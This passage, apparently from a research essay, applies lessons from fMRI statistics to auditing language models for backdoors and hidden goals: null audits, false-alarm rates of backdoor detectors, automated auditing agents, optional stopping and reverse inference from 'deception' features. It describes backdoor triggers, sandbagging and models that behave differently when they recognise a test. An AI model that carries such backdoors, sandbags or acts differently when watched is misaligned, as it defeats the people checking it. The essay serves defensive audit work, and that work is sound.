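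The original paper said its results called some 40,000 fMRI studies into question. *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) changed this to "a number of fMRI studies" and limited the warning about interpretation to "weakly significant" results. The same researchers later estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 published studies had used the worst setting, a formula with a cluster-forming threshold of 0.01. *Which Findings from the Functional Neuroimaging Literature Can We Trust?* (Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada, 2016) reanalysed data from real tasks to find which significant clusters would survive control of the false discovery rate at 5%. With a threshold of 0.001, all but one did. With 0.01, a cluster reliably survived only if its original p-value was 0.00001 or less.

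In *Cluster failure or power failure?* (2020), Stephanie Noble and colleagues tested the permutation-based correction on real task data and found that it missed many true effects. Null data cannot reveal this problem because they contain no true effects, so a validation needs to measure missed effects as well as false positives.

### From null scans to null audits

A null audit is a complete audit of a model known to be clean. The simplest plan is to hold out each clean model in turn. The auditor removes one model from the reference set, treats it as the suspect, and repeats every step of the audit, including the choice of prompts, the standardisation, the search over features and any reading of transcripts. She records whether the audit raises an alarm, then returns the model to the set before testing the next. Anyone who makes a judgement during the audit should not know that the model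 is clean.

Measuring a rank test's false alarm rate by treating each clean model in turn as the suspect is circular. Suppose there are 20 clean models, and the rule is to flag a suspect that outscores all the others. Unless models tie for the top score, exactly one of the 20 will be flagged, whatever the scores are. The measured false alarm rate is therefore always 5%, even if every real suspect comes from a different training recipe and would outscore all 20 whether or not it is clean.

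Holding out one clean model at a time is more informative when the rule has a fixed cut-off, such as three standard deviations above the references, or when a person makes the final decision. Even then, the runs are not independent, because with 20 models any two runs share 18 of their 19 references. One very unusual clean model also inflates the standard deviation in every run but its own, so the number of alarms may vary more, or less, than it would in 20 separate audits.

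The auditor learns more by keeping her reference set fixed and auditing new clean models, ideally ones that other people have trained using recipes outside suppliers might use. Given the reference set, the results are then independent, and they estimate the false alarm rate of the audit she will run. If each audit of a clean model had its own 19 references, the results would estimate the average false alarm rate across reference sets, but 60 audits would require 1,200 models, compared with 79 when they share one set.

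### How many null audits are enough

If k independent null audits raise no alarm, the highest false alarm rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/k).

If a method raises no false alarms in k independent audits of clean models, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). This limit is 39% for 6 audits, 14% for 20 and 4.9% for 60. To get a limit of 1%, the auditor needs 299 audits with no false alarms. For larger k, the limit is roughly 3/k.

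Showing that an audit's false-alarm rate is below 5% takes 59 clean models if none sets off an alarm, 93 if one does, and 124 if two do. An audit with a true rate of exactly 5% has only about a one in 20 chance of testing 60 clean models without an alarm, so a company that insisted on no alarms would reject most sound audits. Asking for evidence that the rate is below 10% would be more realistic. At most 12 alarms in 200 audits of clean models would provide that evidence, and an audit with a true rate of 5% has an 80% chance of meeting this standard.

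Testing even a few clean models can catch serious faults in an audit. If the true false-alarm rate were 70%, as in the worst fMRI settings, six audits of clean models would produce two or more alarms 99% of the time, compared with 3% if the rate were 5%. Khilar discovered the problem with low learning rates from just six clean models, two of which triggered alarms.

In the running example, suppose colleagues train 60 new harmless fine-tunes of the same base model. The auditor runs the full audit on each, using her 19 references, and two have a largest feature score higher than that of any reference. Her estimated false alarm rate is 3.3%, and the true rate could be as high as 10%.

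If nine had raised an alarm, the estimate would be 15%. With a true rate of 5%, nine or more alarms in 60 would occur only 0.3% of the time, so she might conclude that the new models are not exchangeable with the references. But all 60 results depend on the same 19 references, which may simply have scored low. If all 79 models are exchangeable, the nine highest scores all belong to new models with probability

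(60/79) × (59/78) × … × (52/71) = 0.07.

Nine alarms would therefore be weak evidence against exchangeability, but good evidence that this reference set produces too many false alarms. She would need to enlarge the set before relying on it.

### What TrojAI found in its clean models

TrojAI's evaluators had far more clean models than most researchers do. For 12 rounds of the programme, Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector and listed the clean models that at least half of the teams had classified as poisoned. They found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or 7%, with the share ranging from 1% to 14% per round. The average false alarm rate across teams must have been at least half of that 7%, and was probably higher, because the count leaves out models that only a minority of teams flagged.

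Some kinds of models were misjudged more often than others. In the fifth round, whose models classified the sentiment of text, half of the 36 widely misjudged models had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used. In several rounds, the misjudged models had also undergone stronger adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a model harder to fool. These patterns did not appear in every round, and many models with the same traits were judged correctly. Still, the patterns are a reason to include a range of datasets and training methods in a null audit, and to report the false alarm rate for each kind of model.

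Some of these alarms may have had a real cause. A clean model can learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. The evaluators searched for small patches that would make traffic sign classifiers fail and found some that worked on clean models, though less reliably than planted triggers, which nearly always worked. It is unknown whether the widely misjudged models had more such weaknesses than other clean models.

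An error rate measured in one TrojAI round may not apply to the next. Many detectors were extremely sensitive to learning rate and training duration, and teams spent much of their effort tuning their detectors to each round.

### Other detectors with measured false alarms

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) tests image classifiers for backdoors by training a small adapter towards each class and measuring how far the weights have to move. The attacker's target class should need an unusually small change. The method runs this test once with real images and once with synthetic ones, and raises an alarm if both runs flag the same class. It raised 12 alarms on 48 clean models, a false-alarm rate of 25%.

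That average combines false alarm rates of 41.7% for classifiers with ten classes and 8.3% for those with many more. Arazzi and Nocera attribute the difference to chance agreement, which is more likely when there are fewer classes. A false alarm did limited harm in their system, because it triggered an automatic repair that lowered the model's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average.

They also tried measuring an additional layer, which raised the share of target classes correctly identified among backdoored models from 86.7% to 90.9%. On a set of clean models, however, false alarms marked as high-confidence went from none to about two-thirds. A researcher who tested only backdoored models would have adopted the change.

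In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagine a consumer protection authority that orders a model from a training service to check whether the service hides backdoors in its products. The authority specifies the data and the training recipe, so it can train its own clean models the same way, which makes exchangeability unusually easy to defend. It trains 14 clean models and 14 poisoned ones, scores a model by its median distance from the clean ones, and sets the threshold that best separates the two groups. Berta and colleagues tested the method by holding out each of the 28 models in turn.

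They report Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. With the best settings J was 1, meaning no errors, but no false alarms among 14 clean models is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 19%. They had compared 100 combinations of settings on these models, which biases the best score upward, although the settings they chose also made no errors on two of three further model architectures. Several versions achieved a J of 0.86, which means two errors among the 28 models. These could be two false alarms, two misses or one of each. One rival detector classified every model trained on one of the datasets as clean, because its highest score was 14 and its alarm threshold was 100. It raised no false alarms but detected nothing, so its J was 0.

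Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, from 2026, looks for backdoors in language models. It lets a model write freely, which may reproduce fragments of memorised poisoned training data, then searches those fragments for phrases that act as triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

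| Method | Clean models | False alarms | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar, after rescaling | 6 | 0 | 39% |
| Microsoft's scanner | 13 | 0 | 21% |
| Berta and colleagues, best settings | 14 | 0 | 19% |
| Arazzi and Nocera | 48 | 12 | 37% |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, per base model | 50 | 0 | 6% |

The last column uses 95% confidence and assumes the clean models tested are a random sample of the clean models the detector will be used on. Researchers usually train their own clean models with a few fixed recipes, so the false alarm rate could be higher on models trained by others.

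Microsoft's scanner may also miss other kinds of backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's premise on a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model wrote freely, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. With so little evidence of the backdoor, the scanner might well return the same result for such a model as for a clean one.

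## Choosing the test after seeing the suspect

A null audit measures the false alarm rate of a repeatable procedure, but many auditors have no such procedure. They look through the suspect model until something seems odd, and only then decide which layer, feature or prompt to test. If they test the oddity on the same scores where they noticed it, the analysis is circular.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

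Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) illustrate the mistake with stock prices in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*. They compared the temperature on Adak Island in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days, kept the stocks with the strongest correlations, and averaged those correlations. The average was −0.87, but it is useless for forecasting because some of 3,315 stocks are bound to correlate strongly with the temperature over ten days by chance.

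Vul and colleagues wrote their paper because brain-imaging researchers kept reporting correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality traits. Both measurements are noisy, so even a perfect relationship should produce a correlation of only about 0.75. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and got answers for 53. In 28 articles, the researchers had selected voxels that correlated with the trait, then reported the correlation in those same voxels. To show the effect of this selection, Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments with ten people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. Selecting the voxels that passed p < 0.01 and averaging their activity produced very high correlations and convincing scatterplots.

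In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined 134 fMRI papers from five leading journals. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 papers and could not tell whether another 20 had any. They do not think all these papers are wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on its circular analysis.

They also tried a circular analysis on real scans, using a classifier to predict from brain activity what kind of object people were looking at and which question they were answering about it. When the researchers chose the voxels using all the data, the classifier was over 90% accurate on both tasks. It did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the real scans fell to about 75% for the objects, still above chance, and to chance for the questions.

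Correcting the search for multiple tests does not prevent this. In 100 simulations, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used a properly corrected search to find a region that was more active in condition A than in condition D. They then used the same data to compare A with condition B, in which the region was simulated to be as active as in A. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of the simulations.

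An auditor can make the same mistake with the rank p-value. Suppose all 20 models in the running example are clean, and their scores on the 32,000 features are independent and normally distributed. She finds the suspect's highest-scoring feature and ranks the 20 models on that feature. The suspect's score is usually about four standard deviations above average, and each reference has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of scoring higher. The suspect therefore ranks first in more than 99.9% of audits, and she reports p = 0.05 for almost every clean model. If she instead ranks the models by each one's highest score, whichever feature it is on, the false alarm rate is 5%.

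### What the critics disputed

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid one-step test. In their view, the correlations reported afterwards only described what the test had found. In *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009), Nichols and Poline called Vul et al.'s argument overstated and its main points familiar.

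They also disagreed about how much the correlations were inflated. In their *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (2009), Vul and colleagues note that even their critics accepted that the circular ones were inflated. But Lieberman and colleagues thought the inflation was smaller than the original paper had suggested, and argued that the non-circular correlations were underestimates that might really be just as high. Vul and colleagues quote researchers who had treated circular correlations as real measures of strength, including one who called his "insanely strong". Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation explained, which fell from 66% to 31%.

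Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but blamed small samples. In a study of 20 people with a threshold of p < 0.005, only correlations of about 0.6 or more are significant. If the true correlation is 0.4, the study has a 13% chance of detecting it, and the significant correlations average 0.69. This inflation occurs even if the researchers choose the brain region in advance.

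The maximum statistic tests the whole search in one step, so the p-value of 0.05 for the feature that scored 7 is valid. But the auditor noticed the feature because its score was high, so 7 probably overstates how active it is. She needs new prompts to estimate its activity.

### Seventy teams and one dataset

Even a researcher who isn't looking for a particular answer has many choices to make when analyzing data. The Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS) measured how much these choices matter. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, using its usual methods.

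Among the teams, 84% said yes to one hypothesis, between 21% and 37% to each of five others, and only 6% to each of the remaining three. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority (an even split would be 50%). No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and every hypothesis had support from at least four teams, so someone free to choose among the 70 analyses could have found support for all nine.

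Teams often disagreed even when their statistical maps were very similar. The results varied about as much when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same thresholding method and brain region boundaries to every team's maps, though they had suspected that differences in these choices caused the disagreement. Teams with smoother maps were more likely to answer "yes". Some of the variation came from errors. For two hypotheses, seven teams' maps showed effects in the opposite direction from most others, and at least four of these teams had used a model that mixed the effect of possible gains with general brain activity.

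AI analysts vary too. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI agents test hypotheses on three datasets without human help. The agents' conclusions differed widely and depended on their language model and the persona in their prompt. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that the language model and persona still made a difference among methodologically sound analyses, and that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from the agents' analyses did not fit categories drawn up beforehand.

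An interpretability auditor can choose her tests as she goes, and she usually has a reason to find something. If one layer looks normal, she can try another, then different prompts, then a different tool. Corrections for testing a fixed list of sites do not cover this, because nobody can list everything she might have tried.

### Putting the references through the same search

The auditor can correct for choosing the test after seeing the suspect by running the same search on every reference. Suppose she found the score of 7 only in the third layer she tried, and 2 of the 19 references score at least 7 in one or more of those three layers. Then p = (1 + 2)/20 = 0.15.

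It is hard for people to do this properly. In the sandbagging game, the blue team spent 160 person-hours on five models before it was allowed to train them. The same effort per model would take 640 hours for 20 models, and the auditors would learn as they went along. An automated auditing agent can start afresh each time:

1. Before anyone examines the suspect, the auditor fixes the agent's language model, instructions, tools and budget, and the scale for its final suspicion score.
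2. She gives the 20 models random code names and removes anything else that could identify the suspect.
3. She runs a new copy of the agent on each model. The agent can investigate however it likes, but has no memory of the other audits.
4. She ranks the suspect's suspicion score among all 20.

The agent's score for a model depends only on the model and the agent's random choices, however complicated the search is. If the models are exchangeable, the scores are too, so the rank p-value is valid even if the agent has poor judgement. For example, the prompt that led Prasanna, Tay and Westover's auditor to report a quirk in 92% of trials on a clean model would raise the references' scores as well as the suspect's. This would reduce power but would not raise the false alarm rate.

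*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* describes experiments close to this design. An auditing agent gives each fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers ran 20 separate audits of each of eight malicious and five benign models. They set the alarm threshold using the benign models' scores. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%.

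Giving the agent more tools did not always help, because extra tools can also find more suspicious behaviour in benign models. One version of the agent could read the training data, question the models and run a safety test adapted to the suspected attack. It detected 47.7% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. When the researchers added a tool that summarised all the training data, detection fell to 4.2%, although it rose slightly at a 5% false alarm rate. A few audits of benign models had probably received very high scores, which raised the threshold for the 1% rate. Some high scores for benign models were partly deserved. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent.

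The 1% rate comes from 100 audits of only five benign models, so treating the audits as independent would be pseudoreplication.

Whole-number scores also produce ties, which reduce the test's power. Averaging several runs per model makes ties rarer and reduces the effect of luck in any one run. The auditor has to use the same number of runs for every model, because a suspect with only one run would have a more variable score than the references.

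Repeated runs add to the computation required. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times per model with each set of tools, and let it write about 25,000 tokens per run. Testing 20 models this way with one set of tools would take 320 runs and about 8 million tokens, not counting the tools' output.

The method fails if the agent can tell which model is the suspect. In the fine-tuning experiments, the agent's instructions include the models' identifiers and the name of the training data file. The paper's examples use neutral names such as "dataset.json", but a file named after a well-known public dataset would suggest that the model was harmless. A system prompt that only the suspect uses could also reveal which model it is.

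Memory between runs causes a different problem. If the agent keeps notes and audits the suspect last, it will have practised on 19 other models first. If the auditor cannot prevent this, she can audit the models in random order. The suspect is then equally likely to be in any position, so the test remains valid, although practice makes the scores noisier.

She also must not use the suspect to develop the agent. If she adds a tool because it revealed something odd in that model, her choice is part of a search that she ran on the suspect but not on the reference models. Sheshadri and colleagues used a subset of 12 models to develop their tools. An auditor could similarly develop hers on models outside the 20 she plans to compare.

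### Fixed plans, fresh prompts and decoys

If the auditor already has a specific suspicion, she can avoid the search by writing down one feature, one set of prompts and one statistic before she ranks the suspect. This takes little effort and loses no statistical power to a wider search. But Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues point out that registering plans in advance would not have prevented the variation they found. The 70 teams could each have followed a fixed plan and still disagreed, so another reasonable plan might have given the auditor a different answer.

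She can make some choices after seeing the models' scores, as long as she doesn't yet know which model is the suspect. For example, she could look through all 20 unlabelled models and choose the feature with the highest score in any of them. A clean suspect will have that score only one time in 20. Vul and colleagues similarly recommend choosing the brain region before looking at the personality data.

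Fresh prompts help confirm that an oddity is real. The auditor chooses a feature using one set of prompts and scores it again on another, much as Vul and colleagues suggest choosing voxels with half the scanner runs and measuring the effect in the other half. If the first score was high only because of the particular prompts used, the second will probably be lower.

However, fresh prompts cannot replace fresh models. Suppose again that all 20 models are clean and the scores are normally distributed, but that half the variation comes from lasting differences between models and half from the choice of prompts. The auditor picks the suspect's highest feature on one set of prompts and ranks the models on a fresh set. The suspect still comes first about 59% of the time, because the lasting difference that helped her pick the feature also raises the suspect's score on the fresh prompts. The rate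 would be 5% only if the prompts caused all the variation.

Testing the suspect on new prompts can confirm that it has an unusual feature, but the auditor needs other models to find out how often a clean model has one equally unusual. Vul and colleagues similarly conceded that brain-scan researchers may need to check their results on different people, not just on new scans of the same people. If the supplier provides a second model made in the same way, the auditor can choose the feature in the first model and test it in the second.

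Decoys are hypotheses that are false by design. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, use them in a procedure called Janus, which looks for the kinds of question a language model tends to get wrong. Janus starts with a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and measures how much the error rate differs between questions with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes/no labels to create decoys. If L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, and R and D the numbers of each that exceed some threshold, the estimated share of false findings is

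(L/K) × D / R.

Suppose 10 of 41 properties and 3 of 100 decoys exceed the threshold. The estimate is 0.41 × 3/10, or 12%, which is above the 10% limit, so Janus would need a different threshold. Any property that passes must also show a difference of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, on questions set aside for checking.

Janus confirmed six patterns in a test built to contain a strong one. In that test, the model's error rate rose from 7.5% to 65% when it had to look up several facts in sequence. Janus confirmed no patterns on two public benchmarks. In a separate analysis of one benchmark, a 36-point difference shrank to 5 points on the questions set aside, which suggests that selection had exaggerated the difference.

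Janus does not guarantee any particular false discovery rate. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that every pattern was false, Janus still confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with the same final check. Increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 reduced the worst rate to about 3.7%. Janus also had less than a 10% chance of confirming a single real difference of 5 to 15 points, so finding nothing on the benchmarks does not rule out moderate effects.

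Because Janus compares questions within one model, it cannot show that the model is abnormal. An auditor could still use decoys to check whether her agent tends to find whatever it looks for. If she suspects that a model favours one country, she could ask the agent to investigate 20 countries without saying which one prompted the audit. If the agent found equally strong evidence for several others, that would undermine her suspicion. Decoys are most useful when she has a specific suspicion and few references. But a clean model may favour some countries too, so the suspected country's rank is not automatically a valid p-value.

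### Auditing one checkpoint after another

Developers may audit a model repeatedly during training and stop as soon as they find a problem. This is called optional stopping, and it raises the false alarm rate. Suppose an auditor gives the test for favouring a country to ten successive checkpoints, with 20 new questions each time, and raises an alarm if any checkpoint picks the favoured answer at least 15 times. A neutral model has a 2.1% chance of setting off the alarm at each checkpoint, but a 19% chance of setting it off at least once across all ten.

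With alpha spending, the auditor divides the 5% among the checkpoints in advance. She could allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each one after that. The total never exceeds 5%, however many checkpoints there are.

She could also use e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis, which nobody can expect to profit from if the hypothesis is true, so a large payout is evidence against it. She can multiply e-values from successive tests together if each new one has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever the earlier results were. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%, no matter when she stops.

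For the country test, suppose she bets that a biased model would pick the favoured answer three times in four. Each favoured answer multiplies the e-value by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each other answer multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. For a neutral model, these multipliers average 1. A checkpoint with 13 favoured answers out of 20 has an e-value of 1.5¹³ × 0.5⁷ ≈ 1.52.

| Checkpoint | Favoured answers | Total so far | p-value of the total | Alpha-spending limit | Product of e-values |
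|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0.13 | 0.025 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 14 of 20 | 27 of 40 | 0.019 | 0.0125 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 14 of 20 | 41 of 60 | 0.0031 | 0.00625 | 32 |

Both methods raise an alarm at the third checkpoint, although no single checkpoint reached 15. With e-values, the auditor can add more questions or checkpoints whenever she likes, but she has to choose the size of the bias she is betting on before seeing the answers. If the model really picked the favoured answer 55% of the time, this e-value would tend to shrink.

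An auditor cannot simply multiply e-values from successive checkpoints if they are based on ranks among reference models. A clean model that outscores every reference at one checkpoint will often do so at the next, because it is still much the same model. Suppose she assigns an e-value of 10 for first place among 20 models and 10/19 for any other place, which averages 1 for a clean model. Two first places in a row give a product of 100, which at most 1% of clean models should reach. If the ranks never change, 5% of them reach it.

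Alpha spending still works with ranks, but allowing a 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten checkpoints would require 199 references. If the auditor has checkpoints of her 19 references from the same ten stages of training, she can instead find each reference's highest score over all ten checkpoints, and raise an alarm as soon as the suspect's score exceeds all 19 of these. If the suspect is clean and exchangeable with the references, the chance of a false alarm at any point in training is at most 5%.

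## From a statistical anomaly to a claim of misalignment

In the running example, the suspect's largest feature score ranks first among 20 models, so p = 0.05. Suppose that the feature has the label "deception". Before the auditor can report that the model has a hidden goal, she has to defend four claims, each of which is meant to follow from the one before:

1. The suspect's score is extreme among clean models.
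2. The suspect probably came from a different process than they did.
3. It has a defect.
4. The defect is a backdoor or a hidden goal.

The p-value supports only the first claim, and only if the references are clean, she scored all 20 models the same way, and she accounted for the whole search. One clean suspect in 20 gets this result by luck, so she also needs some idea of how often suspects come from a different process. A different process may be harmless, such as a lower learning rate or training on a narrow subject. Even a real defect may be an ordinary one, such as a bug in data processing that makes the model give incoherent answers.

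Suppose a company audits 1,000 downloaded models, with these results:

| Kind of model | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made like the references | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| Made differently but harmless | 90 | 40% | 36 |
| Ordinary defect | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Backdoor or hidden goal | 5 | 80% | 4 |

Of the 89 alarms, 44 (49%) come from models made differently from the references, 8 (9%) from defective models, and 4 (4%) from models with a backdoor or a hidden goal. The test performs as claimed on models made like the references, but an auditor who took every alarm as proof of a hidden goal would be wrong in 85 of the 89 cases.

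### A "deception" feature can be active for other reasons

Neuroscientists often infer what a person is thinking or feeling from which part of the brain is active. Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) calls this reverse inference. A researcher knows from earlier studies that some mental process activates a brain area, sees activity there, and concludes that the process is taking place. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because other processes may activate the same area. In one of Poldrack's examples, researchers scanned mother rats and concluded that nursing pups is more rewarding than cocaine, because nursing produced more activity in the striatum, an area associated with reward.

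The press has made the same mistake. In 2011 a newspaper article cited activity in the insular cortex as evidence that people love their iPhones. In a letter signed by 44 other neuroscientists, Poldrack replied that studies of decision making more often associate this area with negative emotions than with positive ones.

Reverse inference can still provide some evidence, and Poldrack uses Bayes' theorem to measure how much. If X is the mental process and Z is activity in the area, then

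P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)].

P(X) is the prior, the probability of the process before anyone looks at the scan. How much the scan should change that probability depends on how much more often the area is active with the process than without it. Poldrack looked up Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language, in a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. It was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%), so activity there is about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it. This ratio is called the Bayes factor or likelihood ratio, and by a common convention anything below 3 is weak evidence. A ratio of 2.3 raises a prior of 50% to only 69%. A smaller region within the area had a higher ratio of 4.5.

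For the "deception" feature, suppose the auditor has a collection of answers that she knows to be deceptive or honest. The feature is active in 80% of the deceptive answers and 20% of the honest ones, which include crime fiction, advice about fraud and plain denials. The likelihood ratio is 4. If one answer in 100 is deceptive, the probability that an answer with the feature active is deceptive is

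(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.99) = 3.9%.

A narrower feature, active in 40% of deceptive answers and 0.5% of honest ones, would miss more deception, but its likelihood ratio would be 80 and the probability of deception would rise to 45%. She can't get either rate from the label alone. Researchers who build a deception probe usually start by making a model deceive and recording its activations, which shows only how often the feature is active in deceptive answers. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* calls the equivalent step in brain research a "forward inference", and warns that inferring a mental state from brain activity is risky when several states could produce the same pattern.

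Comparing the suspect model with the 19 references rules out some innocent explanations. All 20 models receive the same prompts, so a detective story among the prompts would tend to raise every model's score. But if the supplier trained the suspect to recognise phishing emails, the feature might be more active in that model for a legitimate reason.

### How many alarms are true

The same theorem gives the share of alarms that are true. Suppose one model in 100 is defective, and the audit has 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. Among 1,000 models, it flags 8 of the 10 defective ones and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so 14% of the alarms are true. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% instead, it flags about one clean model, and 89% of the alarms are true.

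| False alarm rate | Fewest references | 1 in 10 defective | 1 in 100 defective | 1 in 1,000 defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 64% | 14% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99% | 89% | 44% |

For 89% of alarms to be true, the auditor would need at least 999 clean models, and she would probably lose power too. Suppose clean models' scores follow a normal distribution, and defective models' scores follow the same distribution shifted up to give 80% power at the 5% threshold. At the 0.1% threshold, power falls to 27%. About 73% of alarms are then true, but the audit misses about seven in ten defective models.

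The figures in the table also hold only if every clean model is exchangeable with the references. If 90 of the 990 clean models are unusual but harmless, and 10% of those exceed the stricter threshold, they add nine false alarms. The share of alarms that are true then drops from 89% to 45%, and adding more ordinary references would not raise it.

In the running example, a clean suspect ranks first among 20 models with probability 1/20, and a defective one with probability at most 1. The likelihood ratio for ranking first is therefore at most 20, or n + 1 with n references. If the auditor initially thought the suspect had a 1% chance of being defective, she should now raise that chance to no more than 17%. If she started at 30%, perhaps because users had complained that the model lied to them, the chance could now be as high as 90%.

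### Reproducing the behaviour

An auditor who suspects a backdoor can try to trigger it. Suppose the weights point to a trigger phrase like the one Khilar planted. She writes 40 new questions, each with a wrong answer suggested by the user, and adds the phrase to 20 of them chosen at random. The model accepts the wrong answer on all 20 questions with the phrase and on none of the others. If the phrase made no difference, the chance of this split would be at most one in 138 billion, because there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 questions from 40.

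She needs no reference models for this p-value because she assigned the phrase at random, as Fisher did with the cups in his tea-tasting experiment. Her claim is now about how this one model responds to a phrase, so new prompts are the right sample. But harmless phrases can affect answers too. For example, "My teacher told me" might make many clean models more agreeable. She should therefore also try the phrase on her reference models and judge whether a developer could have wanted the change in behaviour.

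A hidden goal may have no trigger for the auditor to test. If she has seen the model do something suspicious, she can change the prompt so that the behaviour no longer serves the supposed goal, and check whether the behaviour stops. She can also suppress the suspicious feature and rerun the same prompts. For comparison, she should suppress other, equally active features, since any large disturbance to the activations might stop the behaviour.

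Amplifying a feature provides less convincing evidence, because if it makes the suspect model lie, it may make clean models lie too. Sheshadri and colleagues found that altering activations could produce false confessions of misalignment.

Poldrack also recommends combining brain scans with behaviour. In a study of moral dilemmas, researchers inferred from brain activity that some dilemmas engaged people's emotions more than others, and a matching pattern in response times made that inference more credible. But he points out that behaviour can also have several causes. A model that deletes a file may be sabotaging a project or may have misread its instructions.

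### Interpretability tools against the transcript alone

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether an auditor's tools can explain a behaviour without such experiments. They used CHIVE, an automated system that finds odd behaviour in language models and investigates its causes. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a second model looks through them for anything unexpected. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each oddity, each time editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs.

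The researchers used the results to set a prediction task. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also consult one of three tools up to five times: a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to answer questions about activations, or a model trained to describe activations in words. The predictors with tools did no better than the predictor that had only the transcript. This was true for two audited models and three families of predictor, and it remained true after the researchers tried to get the predictors to use the tools better.

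The tools helped in some cases. When a model made a coding mistake because of misleading parameter names, one tool described it as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed the predictor to the cause. In other cases, they missed relevant information or misled the predictor. They usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

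Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of these behaviours were simple, and that anyone able to run the model could find the answer by editing the prompt. In a commentary published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the study, the commentator calls it a fair test but not the strongest case for interpretability. The commentator expects the tools to be most useful where behaviour is hard to test, for example when a model refrains from harm because it has recognised a test without saying so. That is plausible, but a wrong explanation would also be hardest to catch in such cases. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

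Reports on new models contain such claims. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model labelled the internal readouts as connecting awareness of being tested to something Mythos did. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed Mythos's behaviour. CHIVE's results strengthen the objection, because the judge was inferring a cause from readouts.

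An auditor can measure what her tools add by giving the same transcripts to a second auditor who doesn't have the tools. If both reach the same verdict, the tools may have corroborated it, but the first auditor should not present the tools' output as the reason for it.

### If misses cost more than false alarms

Some people would object that strict error control is misplaced in safety work, because deploying a dangerous model is far worse than investigating a harmless one. The objection is correct for many decisions. Let P be the probability that a model is defective, M the cost of missing a defect and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if

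P × M > (1 − P) × F.

When 14% of alarms are true, acting on an alarm is justified if a miss does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm. Delaying a deployment for a few days would often meet that condition.

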